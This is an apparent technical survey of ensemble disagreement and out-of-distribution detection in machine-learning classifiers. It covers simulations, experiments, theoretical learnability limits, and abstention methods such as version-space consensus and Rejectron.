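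A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the variance averages 0.02 on photographs that the members find easy and 0.20 on those they find hard, whether the photographs are familiar or shifted. If 10% of familiar photographs and 40% of shifted ones are hard, the mean variance is 0.038 on the familiar set and 0.092 on the shifted set. The members disagree more than twice as much on the shifted set, but only because it contains more hard photographs. Their disagreement adds no information for someone who already knows how uncertain they are.

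Xia and Bouganis saw much the same pattern with unknown classes. At a given average member entropy, disagreement was similar on familiar and unfamiliar images, though slightly higher on the textures. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) partly explains why the two quantities are hard to separate. Both come from the same scores in the network's last layer, which limits how differently they can behave.

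Abe and colleagues also asked what disagreement measures. The Brier score, a common penalty for predictions, is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. On each photograph, the members' average Brier score exceeds the ensemble's by exactly the variance, so the variance measures how much averaging the members' predictions improves the score.

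Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with that from a single larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly the same overall performance on CIFAR-10, and both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same photographs. The ensemble's networks thus seem to disagree on images that are hard for a network of their size, whether or not those images are unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues conclude that a larger single network can provide the benefits usually attributed to an ensemble's diversity, though they do not dispute that an ensemble outperforms its own members.

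### Finding errors with a limited number of reviewers

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, studied a related problem in which a newsroom runs several detectors of faked video but has time to check only a small share of the results, so it wants to check the ensemble's errors first. They asked whether disagreement among the detectors ranks errors better than the entropy of the averaged prediction, which already includes disagreement.

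Their mathematical model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each case comes from either an ordinary regime or a shifted regime in which the members are noisier. Member $m$ produces the score

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m,$$

and a positive score favours the class $+1$. The term $y\mu$ pushes every member towards the correct class. The term $u$ is random ambiguity that all members share, with standard deviation $s$. The last term, $\varepsilon_m$, is noise specific to one member, with standard deviation $\tau_0$ in the ordinary regime and a larger $\tau_1$ in the shifted one.

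The members differ only in $\varepsilon_m$, so a wide scatter of scores suggests that the case comes from the shifted regime. Averaging $M$ members reduces the variance of this noise to $\tau^2/M$ but does not reduce the shared ambiguity $u$. In a large ensemble, most of the remaining errors therefore come from $u$, and the scatter contains no information about it.

Bernardino and Aparicio turned this into a bound. Suppose the ensemble's average score lies at a distance $r$ from zero, and let $\Delta(r)$ be the probability of a wrong answer in the shifted regime minus that in the ordinary regime. This difference is never negative, and

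$$\Delta(r) \le \frac{0.23}{M}\cdot\frac{\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2}{s^2}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, the difference is at most 22 percentage points for three members, 6.6 points for ten and 1.3 points for fifty. Over the same range, the divergence between the scatter's distributions in the two regimes rises from 5.8 to 26 to 142. Adding members therefore makes a shifted case much easier to recognise, but recognising one becomes less useful for predicting an error.

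They also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members under 40 combinations of settings. The ensembles were wrong on 2.3% to 9.7% of the cases, and reviewers could check 10%. In all 40 combinations, ranking by disagreement caught a smaller share of the errors than ranking by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. A score that used the model's own formulas to combine the average with the scatter beat entropy by at most 3.7 points.

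Disagreement did so badly partly because it gives too much weight to scatter. For two classes and a small scatter, it is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the members' scores. Take one case with an average probability of 0.9 and a variance of 0.81, and another with a probability of 0.55 and a variance of 0.09. The approximation is rough for the larger variance, but it gives disagreements of about 0.036 and 0.011. A reviewer who follows disagreement opens the confident case first, although the other is much more likely to be wrong.

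The results depend on the model, and the study includes no trained detector. The bound applies to ensembles that average scores, but the simulated ensembles average probabilities. In a noisier setting with error rates of 11% to 15%, the loss from using disagreement was smaller, at 12 to 21 points. Every simulated case has a correct class, so the result concerns ordinary errors and does not show how well disagreement detects unknown classes.

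### Tests on trained models in 2025 and 2026

Turkoglu and colleagues compared disagreement and entropy as ways to detect unknown classes. They took a small vision transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on a large image collection, and trained four copies of it further on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.825 and an FPR@95 of 57.0%, compared with 0.819 and 56.7% for entropy.

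These figures come from a single run, so the differences are too small to favour either score. Disagreement was clearly worse than entropy in the 2022 experiment, but not in this one. The reason for the change is unclear, because the two experiments used different networks, numbers of classes and unfamiliar images, and only the later one used pretrained ensemble members.

Disagreement was still weaker than top-class probability at detecting ordinary errors. The ensemble classified 85.1% of the CIFAR-100 test photographs correctly. Refusing the 20% with the lowest top-class probability raised its accuracy on the rest to 94.2%, while refusing the 20% with the most disagreement raised it to 92.4%. The difference is in the same direction as in Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations, but much smaller. On these results, an engineer who wants one score for both ambiguous and unfamiliar photographs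 would do better with the averaged prediction.

The experiment also shows that a large average difference can be misleading. The four transformers disagreed 3.2 times as much on the unfamiliar photographs as on the familiar ones, yet the FPR@95 was 57%, because some familiar photographs also caused strong disagreement and the two sets of disagreement scores overlapped heavily. In another ensemble, whose members shared most of their parameters, disagreement increased by a larger factor than entropy did (3.4 against 3.0) but had a lower AUROC (0.827 against 0.839).

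Disagreement does perform better in some recent tests. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a five-member ensemble for intensive-care records had to recognise newborns' records as unfamiliar. Disagreement achieved an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for top-class confidence. The comparison used only one trained ensemble. It also left out the members' average entropy, so it cannot show whether disagreement added anything to the members' own uncertainty.

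*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) used a related measure of disagreement to discard corrupted ImageNet photographs. The method controls how many ordinary images it discards by setting its threshold from the disagreement on ordinary validation images. From the 0.6 quantile upwards, it discarded enough corrupted photographs that those it still classified did not reduce accuracy. These photographs, like those of Abe and colleagues, still showed known classes.

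Deep ensembles also remain good detectors overall. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that they separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers better than a single network and two methods that imitate an ensemble with fewer computing resources. This supports using several networks but does not show that their disagreement caused the improvement. Training the members to disagree can make disagreement a better detector, as *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) found with satellite images.

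### Predictions other than classes

Disagreement may be a better signal of unfamiliar inputs when the ensemble members predict quantities instead of classes. A network that outputs only a number has no predictive entropy to limit how far the members' predictions can spread.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of cars with sloping fastback rears. The spread of the networks' predictions distinguished estate cars from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.883, better than the other two methods compared. But it hardly distinguished notchbacks (AUROC 0.562), whose shape is closer to that of the training cars. Even for estate cars, the spread in predicted pressure grew by only 11% while the error grew by 35%. Tangsali and colleagues point out that disagreement involves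 no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so only testing can show whether it responds to a particular kind of unfamiliar input.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program that controls a simulated lunar lander, using nine kinds of fault. Disagreement among networks that predict the lander's next state ranked fourth, with a mean AUROC of 0.720. The best detector, at 0.874, also used an ensemble of such networks, but it measured how far their closest prediction was from the state that followed. An image classifier has no such outcome to compare with its answer when it must decide whether to abstain.

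### Larger networks may disagree less

The size of the members may also matter. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that members disagree less when each is the average of several networks. Averaging independent networks in groups of ten reduces the variance between members to a tenth of that between individual networks. The variance falls both near the training data and far from it, so the new members agree more on unfamiliar inputs without having learned anything about them.

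The paper suggests that a wide network may behave like such an average internally. It also found that disagreement declined similarly as networks trained on handwritten digits became wider. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports similar agreement in networks that process graphs, such as maps of connected traffic sensors. Independently trained members learned very similar functions and still agreed on shifted data where their errors grew.

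There is also a theoretical objection to treating the amount of disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the variance between fully trained members is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct uncertainty, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting values and $\tau$ describes what was plausible before training. Changing $\alpha$ can therefore make the same ensemble appear more or less uncertain. A constant factor does not change how the inputs rank by uncertainty, so it would not affect the AUROC, but a threshold chosen for one ensemble could be badly wrong for another.

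The theory is incomplete for real networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still ranks deep ensembles among the best methods for measuring uncertainty. But it lists as open questions how an ensemble's diversity relates to its reliability on shifted data, and whether anyone can prevent the loss of disagreement in large models without the computation a full ensemble requires.

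## A cat-or-dog classifier shown an aeroplane: what agreement between classifiers measures

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, and several such classifiers may agree. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores and larger ensembles cannot fully fix this. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, whereas OOD detection needs the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

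### The label and the source

If cats and dogs are equally common, an ideal classifier gives a photograph $x$ the probability

$$P(\text{cat} \mid x, \text{cat or dog}) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat})}{p(x \mid \text{cat}) + p(x \mid \text{dog})}.$$

The classifier's output depends only on the ratio of the two densities. Suppose an aeroplane's tail fin looks a little like a pointed ear, so that the photograph is 100 times as likely among cat photographs as among dog photographs. Five ideal classifiers would then all return "cat" with 99% probability, even if such a photograph would almost never occur among either.

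By Bayes' rule, the probability that the photograph is OOD is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar photographs and $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar ones. The cat-or-dog probability determines none of these three quantities.

A generative model estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$, the distribution of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below zero describes the familiar numbers worse but detects unfamiliar ones better,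 because it rates larger numbers as more suspicious. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible.

Label uncertainty can still be a useful clue, and Li and colleagues accept that scores based on it sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. They claim that some errors will remain however well anyone measures label uncertainty.

### Where the two kinds of uncertainty come apart

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. A good classifier should be unsure which label to give such a photograph, even though it is familiar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000. Uncertainty scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

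Ordinary mistakes cause a similar overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined networks trained on partly wrong labels and found that familiar images they misclassified with low confidence had energy scores much like those of OOD images. If a system only has to decide whether to answer, refusing an image it would have misclassified does no harm. Refusing the desk image, however, withholds an acceptable answer, because either "desk" or "keyboard" would have been acceptable. The overlap also misleads an operator who treats a rise in refusals as a sign that a new kind of object has appeared.

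A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by being certain about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks. Large networks make similar mistakes. Every uncertainty score the researchers tried did about as well as guessing at flagging photographs of striped surfaces, which are not an ImageNet class.

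They also measured how common such failures are, using 14 ImageNet models and three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plants and animals. The mean FPR@95 was 66.5% for the highest softmax probability and more than 60% for entropy, energy and the highest score before softmax. The last three scores accepted only about half of the texture images, but most models accepted 70% to 85% of the images in ImageNet-OOD.

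The language example is less convincing. It uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs, but about 95% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia were accepted based on the uncertainty scores. The caption pairs, however, carry the same three labels as the training data, so a user might well want the model to answer them, and accepting them isn't necessarily an error.

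A detector can also ignore the final probabilities and examine the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its class scores. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features $e(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, taking into account how much the features normally vary:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within classes. Li and colleagues tested this detector on a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the AUROC was 0.537. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested only one network, but other networks trained on the same three classes would not need such a feature either, so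 an ensemble could easily agree that a dog is a cat.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this advantage, which real detectors lack, the classifier could not completely separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. They also restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that worked best for each unfamiliar set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that helped with one set often hurt with another, so a designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will appear cannot choose the right ones.

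*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found the same gap with other detectors. In 19 test settings, a classifier with access to labelled OOD examples detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without that access matched it. But Balachandran traced one failure to a faulty benchmark. A detector for scanned documents scored 0.326, far below chance, when memos served as the unknown class. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of familiar documents included them, so classifying them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A poor benchmark result therefore supports Li and colleagues' argument only if the supposedly unknown class really was unknown.

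### Disagreement with unlimited training data

Ensemble members might still disagree about the aeroplane, and many researchers treat this disagreement as the part of uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Li and colleagues challenge this view by considering what happens as the training set grows.

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is a probability distribution that describes which parameter values remain plausible after training. A deep ensemble is roughly a small sample from it. Each additional photograph of a cat or dog makes some parameter values less plausible, so the posterior narrows. With unlimited photographs it collapses, and the members' disagreement falls to zero on every input, including aeroplanes. Aeroplanes are still OOD, so Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement must measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

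Suppose, for example, that each member computes the log-odds of "cat" over "dog" as $wx$, where $x$ measures how pointed the ears look and the member learns the slope $w$ from data. After 100 photographs, the plausible slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After 10,000 photographs, the standard deviation is 0.05, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The aeroplane's tail fin gives it $x = 3$. Members one standard deviation either side of the mean give "cat" probabilities of 82% and 99% after 100 photographs, and 94.5% and 95.9% after 10,000. The extra data make the members agree more closely, but their answer is still wrong.

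Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network pretrained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained only a new final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the posterior over that layer's parameters with a Gaussian (the Laplace approximation). As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single network with no posterior.

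Both examples use a linear rule, whose predictions for cats and dogs determine its predictions for everything else. A flexible network can fit every cat and dog in many ways that differ on aeroplanes. Google PAIR's 2023 explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* bases its case for ensembles on these differences. Flexible networks could therefore still disagree somewhat about aeroplanes even after training on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs.

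The objection weakens the argument, since unlimited data need not eliminate disagreement, but disagreement is still not a dependable warning. Any that remains comes from the design of the network and its random starting values, because the data no longer favour one member over another. Ordinary training does not guarantee that it will remain on the inputs where it is needed. Google PAIR acknowledges that the benefit depends heavily on the type of model, and wide networks may agree even on unfamiliar inputs.

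### Training on examples of "anything else"

A classifier can be given an extra class for everything that is neither a cat nor a dog, but that class covers only things similar to its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

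Outlier exposure uses outside examples without adding a class. It trains the network to be uncertain about them by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, $u$ gives every known class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outside examples. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this improved detection on most sets of unknown classes that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outside examples. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that were blurred, noisy or from another collection. A network trained to be unsure about unusual images may stop recognising a familiar object in a poor photograph.

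Training on out-of-distribution images worked much better in a hospital setting. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) studied CheXnet, a network that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. If a clerk mislabels a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray, CheXnet may report lung disease, which could push a patient with an urgent condition down the queue.

CheXnet calculates a separate probability for each of 14 conditions. Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low. But low probabilities alone would not distinguish a knee from a healthy chest, which has none of the conditions either. Wollek and colleagues therefore added a fifteenth class, "no finding", for healthy chests, and trained the network to give all 15 classes low probabilities when the image shows something other than a chest. They reject an image only if every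 class's probability is below that class's threshold. They call this in-distribution voting, though the votes come from the classes of one network and not from an ensemble.

They tested the rule on varied X-rays of other body parts, X-rays of arms and shoulders, and X-rays of children's hands. The table gives the AUROC for each and, for comparison, includes two detectors that used no outside images.

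| Detector | Outside images used in training | Varied body parts | Arms and shoulders | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | None | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Voting rule | 3,088 everyday photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Voting rule | 3,088 hand X-rays | 0.793 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| Voting rule | 8,179 hand X-rays | 0.711 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
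| Voting rule | 1,544 photographs and 1,544 varied X-rays | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The variety of the outside examples mattered more than their number. With only hand X-rays as outside examples, the network recognised other hands perfectly but did much worse on other body parts, and adding more hand X-rays made it worse still. The mixture of photographs and varied X-rays worked almost perfectly without harming the diagnosis of chest conditions, but very large sets of outside images lowered the mean AUROC for diagnosis by up to three percentage points.

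Wollek and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.5 for CheXnet alone, but this is a weak baseline because it represents a system that cannot refuse any input. The Mahalanobis result, which averaged 0.982 without any outside examples, is more informative. It suggests that a network's features can be enough to detect unfamiliar images when they look very different from the familiar ones, though cats and dogs are a harder case.

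The voting rule's success is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument. They accept that an extra class can work if its examples represent what the system will meet in use. A radiology department can list the body parts it X-rays and collect images of each. Li and colleagues' counterexample is autonomous driving, where unfamiliar objects will certainly appear but may differ every time.

### Larger networks and broader training

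Another way to give a network more useful features is to train it first on a much larger and more varied collection of images. Li and colleagues found that this generally helps. The largest model in their comparison, DINOv2 ViT-G, accepted 45% to 56% of the ImageNet-OOD photographs, depending on the score used, compared with 77% to 82% for a standard ResNet-50. But even with labelled OOD examples, its features left an error (one minus the AUROC) of more than 5%.

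Some of the apparent improvement comes from networks that have already seen the supposedly unknown classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, which developers often use for initial training. Li and colleagues found that networks trained this way were much better at detection but hardly differed in accuracy on the known classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that detection usually improves as a network reaches a reasonable accuracy, but that sophisticated training methods which raise accuracy further can make detection worse.

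The newest networks still perform poorly on the most difficult unfamiliar images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that are labelled as a known class but show something else. One, labelled as an electric ray, shows a different fish, a Denison barb. The best of their eight networks trained or adapted on ImageNet labels, a model with seven billion parameters, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, compared with 80.2% for a ResNet-50.

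They also tested a modern form of the "anything else" class. Some models can measure how well an image matches a word, which allows a designer to describe outsiders without collecting photographs of them. If $a(x, t)$ is the strength of the match between image $x$ and word $t$, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x, t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x, \hat t_m)},$$

where the $t_c$ are the names of known classes and the $\hat t_m$ are names of other things, taken from a dictionary or suggested by a language model. A low score means that the image matches the outside words better. No combination of model and detector in the study, including those with word lists, achieved an FPR@95 below 51%. This is a deliberately hard test, since people had already mistaken every one of these photographs for a known class. Even so, an image that resembles a known class is the kind most likely to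 win a confident, unanimous vote.

### When OOD detection can be learned

These experiments leave open whether some undiscovered method could detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), proved that none can if it learns only from familiar data and must work for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources. They call detection learnable if, as the number $n$ of training examples grows, the expected error of the learned rule approaches that of the best available rule:

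$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\text{learned rule}) - \inf_{h} R(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0.$$

The risk $R$ weights errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs by how often each kind of input occurs. The same bound $\varepsilon(n)$ must hold for every pair of sources considered.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a learner trained only on familiar inputs cannot, in many cases, learn the best rule for refusing inputs. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones are indistinguishable from each other, and a perfect rule could separate the rest. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts the indistinguishable inputs and is wrong on 2% of all inputs. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule refuses the indistinguishable inputs and is again wrong on 2%. The opposite choice gives an error of 18% in either case. Familiar training data don't show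 what share of inputs will be unfamiliar, so the learner cannot know which choice is better.

Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be impossible to learn even when the sources don't overlap. For the usual kinds of neural network, they proved that it is learnable for all non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to detectors judged by AUROC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only difficulty.

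Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made learning easier by allowing the necessary number of examples to depend on the sources. Even then, detection for all non-overlapping sources remained impossible, because any finite sample of familiar inputs is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of the unfamiliar ones. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning method can guarantee an expected error below $\pi(1-\pi)$. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from accepting every input.

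Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection becomes possible. If every unfamiliar input lies farther than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a system can refuse every input that is not within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly refuses fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. A similar method works without a fixed gap if the familiar and unfamiliar sources do not overlap and the density of at least one of them varies smoothly enough, to a degree known in advance. Both guarantees come from comparing the input with the training examples, which counting the members' votes does not do. Fang and colleagues note that in another line of theory the learner also receives unlabelled test inputs, which give it some evidence of what the unfamiliar source contains.

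## Answering only when every rule that fits the data agrees

A consensus rule can require agreement among all the classifiers that fit the training data, which is much stricter than requiring agreement among an ensemble of five networks. The designer chooses a class of candidate classifiers in advance and keeps every candidate that labels all the training examples correctly. The system answers a new input only if all the remaining candidates, called the version space, give it the same label. If the correct classifier is among the candidates, this rule never gives a wrong answer, even on inputs unlike any training example.

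### An interval on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each candidate rule labels the numbers inside some interval positive and all others negative. The training examples are positive at 0.3 and 0.6 and negative at 0.1 and 0.9. An interval fits them if it starts after 0.1 but no later than 0.3, and ends no earlier than 0.6 but before 0.9. Infinitely many intervals fit, but we can easily work out where they agree.

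| Input | Labels from the fitting intervals | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | All negative | Negative |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | Mixed | Refuse |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | All positive | Positive |
| Between 0.6 and 0.9 | Mixed | Refuse |
| 0.9 or more | All negative | Negative |

If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coverage is 50% and the selective error is zero. More training examples would narrow the two gaps and raise the coverage.

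The rule also answers "negative" at 50, which is far from all the training data, because it doesn't take distance into account. Any interval that contains both 0.6 and 50 must also contain 0.9, which is negative, so no fitting interval contains 50. The answer is right if the truth is an interval. But if all numbers above 10 are also positive, the rule answers "negative" for all of them and is wrong each time, because all the fitting intervals still agree.

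The designer could allow for this by admitting unions of two intervals as candidates. One interval could then cover 0.3 to 0.6, and the other might or might not cover 50, so the rule abstains on 50. But it also abstains on 0.45, because two short intervals around 0.3 and 0.6 would leave 0.45 out. It abstains on every number except the four training examples.

### The price of never being wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no method that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs than this one. In the example, a method that answers "negative" at 0.7 cannot guarantee zero error, because the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 fits the training data and would make 0.7 positive.

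The designer can apply the rule without listing the candidates. To test an input, the designer adds it to the training data as a positive example and searches for a candidate that fits, then repeats the search with the input as a negative example. If both searches succeed, two fitting candidates disagree about the input, so the system abstains. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, each search is quick to compute.

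The zero-error guarantee holds wherever the inputs come from, but any promise about coverage applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. For a finite class of $|F|$ candidates and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule refuses at most 7.2% of inputs. By the standard bound, a single fitting candidate that answers everything would be wrong on at most 0.8%. In the worst case, removing those errors therefore means refusing about nine times as many inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that for some classes the bound on refusals cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

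With infinitely many candidate classifiers, the coverage can be zero. In one example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one positive and one negative, and the candidates are straight lines. A new point on either arc sticks out beyond its neighbours in the training set, so some line classifies every training example correctly but puts the new point on the wrong side. The method therefore abstains on practically every new input, however large the training set.

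If the inputs instead come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian distributions, the share that a linear classifier must refuse shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. But the bound on this share contains the factor $(\log m)^{d^2}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of measurements per input, so it is weak when $d$ is large.

Noisy labels are a more basic problem. Suppose the true interval runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and the positive label at 0.6 is a mistake. The true interval no longer fits the data, and the remaining candidates all agree on the wrong answer at 0.55. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) aimed to perform as well as the best candidate in the class, rather than to make no errors. They proved that, under a technical condition, a method that may refuse can achieve this and refuses less as the training set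 grows. The method must find the candidate with the fewest training errors, which can take too long to be practical, so they also developed an approximation.

### Translating questions unanimously

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the same principle to language. Their system translates an English question into a formal database query or returns "don't know". They assume that each word contributes a fixed collection of symbols to the query, but the training examples do not show which symbols each word contributes.

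Each training question becomes a row of word counts in a matrix $S$, and its query becomes a row of symbol counts in a matrix $T$. A mapping $M$ from words to symbols fits the data if $SM = T$. In the version that Khani and colleagues used for their main experiment, the entries of $M$ can be any real numbers. All fitting mappings then agree on a new question exactly when its word counts are a sum or difference of multiples of the training questions' counts. For example,

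$$\text{area of Ohio} = \text{cities in Ohio} - \text{cities in Iowa} + \text{area of Iowa}.$$

A system trained on the three questions on the right can therefore translate the one on the left by adding and subtracting their queries.

The system compares only two mappings, although infinitely many usually fit the data. The fitting mappings can be treated as points in a solid region. If some of them translate a question differently, those that agree with the first mapping form a flat slice of the region, which has no volume. A second mapping drawn at random from a ball around the first will miss that slice with probability one. So if the two mappings give exactly the same translation, all the others do too.

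Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer it gave was right. It found the correct symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. The best existing system was right on 91.1%, but without any guarantee.

The perfect record does not follow from the theorem, because real questions violate its assumptions. "Largest", for instance, means "longest" for rivers and "biggest" for cities. Khani and colleagues reduced this problem by using pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, and they discarded training questions that the fitted mapping could not reproduce. The test was also small. The system produced about 165 complete queries, and getting them all right is compatible with a true error rate of almost 2%.

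On artificial data that met the assumptions, the system answered fewer questions when the training sample was unfavourable, but it never answered wrongly. A single best-fitting mapping did make errors on such samples. The guarantee can also hold when a limited number of training labels are corrupted, if the system keeps every mapping that could be right given that many wrong labels, although it then answers fewer questions.

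### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

The arcs show that a system required to make no errors can be forced to abstain on every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead allows a small number of errors and uses the unlabeled test inputs as an additional source of information.

The motivating attack comes from an adversary who knows the classifier, finds one input that it gets wrong, and submits that input thousands of times. If the system decided which inputs to refuse before seeing the batch, and it accepts this one, it will be wrong every time. A system that examines the whole batch before answering can notice the repetition.

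Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled training examples, $n$ unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ on the training examples.
2. Search the class for a candidate $c$ that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. At the start, all test inputs count as accepted.
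3. If $c$ and $h$ disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to answer all inputs not yet refused.

Formally, step 2 maximises the score

$$s(c) = \Pr_{\text{test}}[c \ne h,\ \text{accepted}] - (n+1)\Pr_{\text{train}}[c \ne h],$$

where both probabilities are shares of the actual examples. One disagreement on a training example costs more than the candidate could gain by disagreeing on every test input. The search is itself a form of ordinary training. The designer builds an artificial training set with $n+1$ copies of each training example, labelled as $h$ labels it, and one copy of each accepted test input, labelled the opposite way. The candidate with the fewest errors on this set has the highest score.

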